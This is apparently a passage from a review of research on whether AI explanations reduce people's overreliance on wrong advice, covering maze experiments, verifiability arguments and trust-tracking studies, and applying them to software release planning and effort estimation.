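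They tested the idea in five experiments with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. The simulated AI was right 80% of the time, and its explanation was a highlighted path from the start to its chosen exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. In small and medium mazes, explanations did not clearly change overreliance, although the researchers had predicted a reduction in the medium ones. In the largest mazes, which were 50-by-50 grids, people with explanations followed wrong advice less often and were more accurate.

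In other experiments in the series, overreliance fell more when the explanation was easier to check, for instance when it highlighted a path instead of giving written directions such as "left, up, right". Overreliance also fell when people earned more for a correct answer.

This shows that explanations can help people catch errors in favourable conditions. The researchers built every wrong explanation with a visible flaw, but a real tool's explanation may look sensible even when the answer is wrong.

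In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) generalise the maze result. They argue that explanations help with individual decisions only as far as they let a person verify the answer, and that whether they are faithful to the model is largely irrelevant. Both had worked on the experiment with Bansal, so their defence of explanations doesn't come from a longstanding belief in them.

Fok and Weld's evidence is a table of 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In the five where they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people using the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. Explanations brought no such benefit in the other 24. In three of those, people using the AI did outperform both, but they also did so when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed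 verification, and they don't describe a systematic search for studies.

An explanation can also let a person confirm a right answer without letting them rule out a wrong one. In a maze, a path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the answer is right. If the path crosses a wall, the answer may still be right because another route may exist, so the person has to solve the maze to find out.

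### Measuring trust during use

These experiments count decisions on separate questions. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, instead tried to track trust continuously while 15 people worked with a chatbot on hiring, financial or legal tasks. A hidden observer sometimes added flaws to the answers, or had the chatbot correct or explain them. The system kept two scores from 0 to 1, one for how trustworthy the chatbot was (M) and one for how much the person trusted it (H), and computed

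gap = H − M.

A response counted as over-trust when H exceeded M by more than a threshold of 0.06 to 0.08, depending on the task. At one point in a legal session, for example, H was 0.876 and M was 0.730, a gap of 0.146. A new flaw then lowered M to 0.492, which widened the gap to 0.384.

Across 144 recorded steps, explanations that added information narrowed the gap on one of the four over-trust steps where they appeared, while corrections narrowed it on all six of theirs. This comparison is weak evidence about explanations, because the system raised M after corrections but, by design, never after explanations of this kind. A correction could therefore close the gap without reducing the person's trust in the chatbot.

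The results on human trust are more informative, though the numbers are very small. Trust rose after three of those four explanations, when the system already rated it as too high. A standing warning to verify the output left trust unchanged on 21 of the 26 over-trust steps where it appeared alone. Trust also stayed the same after 16 of 25 added flaws. The label "over-trust" is itself uncertain, because M came from the observer's judgements and a general-knowledge benchmark score, not from measured accuracy on the task. Ding and colleagues present the study as a test of the system, not of what causes trust to change.

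Melo (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering*, proposes measuring Trust Calibration Time, which is how long a developer needs to reach an informed judgement about a suggestion. It runs from when the suggestion and its explanation appear until the developer accepts, changes or rejects the suggestion. Researchers could divide it into time spent reading, inspecting sources, running tests and comparing alternatives. A shorter time isn't always better, since a developer who accepts a subtly wrong patch in ten seconds has trusted it too much. Melo gives a hypothetical example but no data.

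In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, a five-day field study of 15 professional developers, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that participants took an average of 45.4 seconds to interpret unprompted suggestions and 101.4 seconds to interpret those they had requested. The unprompted suggestions may have been easier to understand, or the developers may have examined them less carefully. Determining which would require knowing whether the suggestions were correct, as well as how long people spent on them.

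Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 developers for *Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools* and found that existing tools gave them few efficient ways to judge a suggestion. One developer said they would consider giving up GitHub's Copilot if it ever slowed them down.

### What should carry over to planning

Explanations can increase agreement with both correct and incorrect advice, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to software engineering. A manager cannot verify a story point estimate from word weights or from past issues chosen because they match the estimate. Softtech's staff also trusted incorrect assignments, which is consistent with this finding.

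The maze result should carry over to the parts of a release plan that have a definite answer. A manager can quickly verify that a plan fits the budget and respects dependencies if the tool displays the sums and links. Verifying that it is the best plan is harder. Fok and Weld describe a maze with three exits, where the task is to identify the closest one. They expect that showing the path to the recommended exit wouldn't help much, but that showing the shortest path to each exit would. The equivalent for a release plan is the contrastive answer, though the manager still has to trust that the software found the best version of each plan it compares.

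Planning a release by hand, like solving the largest mazes, is so laborious that even a fairly slow check could be worthwhile. However, release planners have weaker incentives to be careful. Participants in the maze experiments were more careful when an error cost them money, whereas the harm from a poor release plan may come months later and affect somebody else.

Asking people to decide before they see the tool's advice is practical for a single estimate, which takes a few minutes. Drafting a whole release plan first would defeat much of the tool's purpose. A manager could instead list the five features they most expect to see and examine any that are missing from the tool's plan.

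Rejecting a bad plan also doesn't produce a good one. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that is right 10% of the time and two people who can always tell when it is. One is 80% accurate alone and the other 50%. With the AI, they reach

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%.

Both spot every error, but their results still depend mostly on how well they do the task themselves.

Uncertain outcomes make errors harder to define. Suppose two backlog items look identical and a tool gives both 5 points, but one takes two days and the other takes two weeks because a supplier changed its software. If researchers judge reliance by the outcome, following the tool was right once and wrong once, although nobody could have told the items apart. Fok and Weld prefer to judge reliance by whether the person followed the tool or their own judgment according to which was more likely to be right, given what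 was known at the time. For planning, that means comparing the tool's past errors on similar items with the team's own. Many teams could do this for effort estimates using existing records, but not for the value of features they never built, because there are no past errors to compare.
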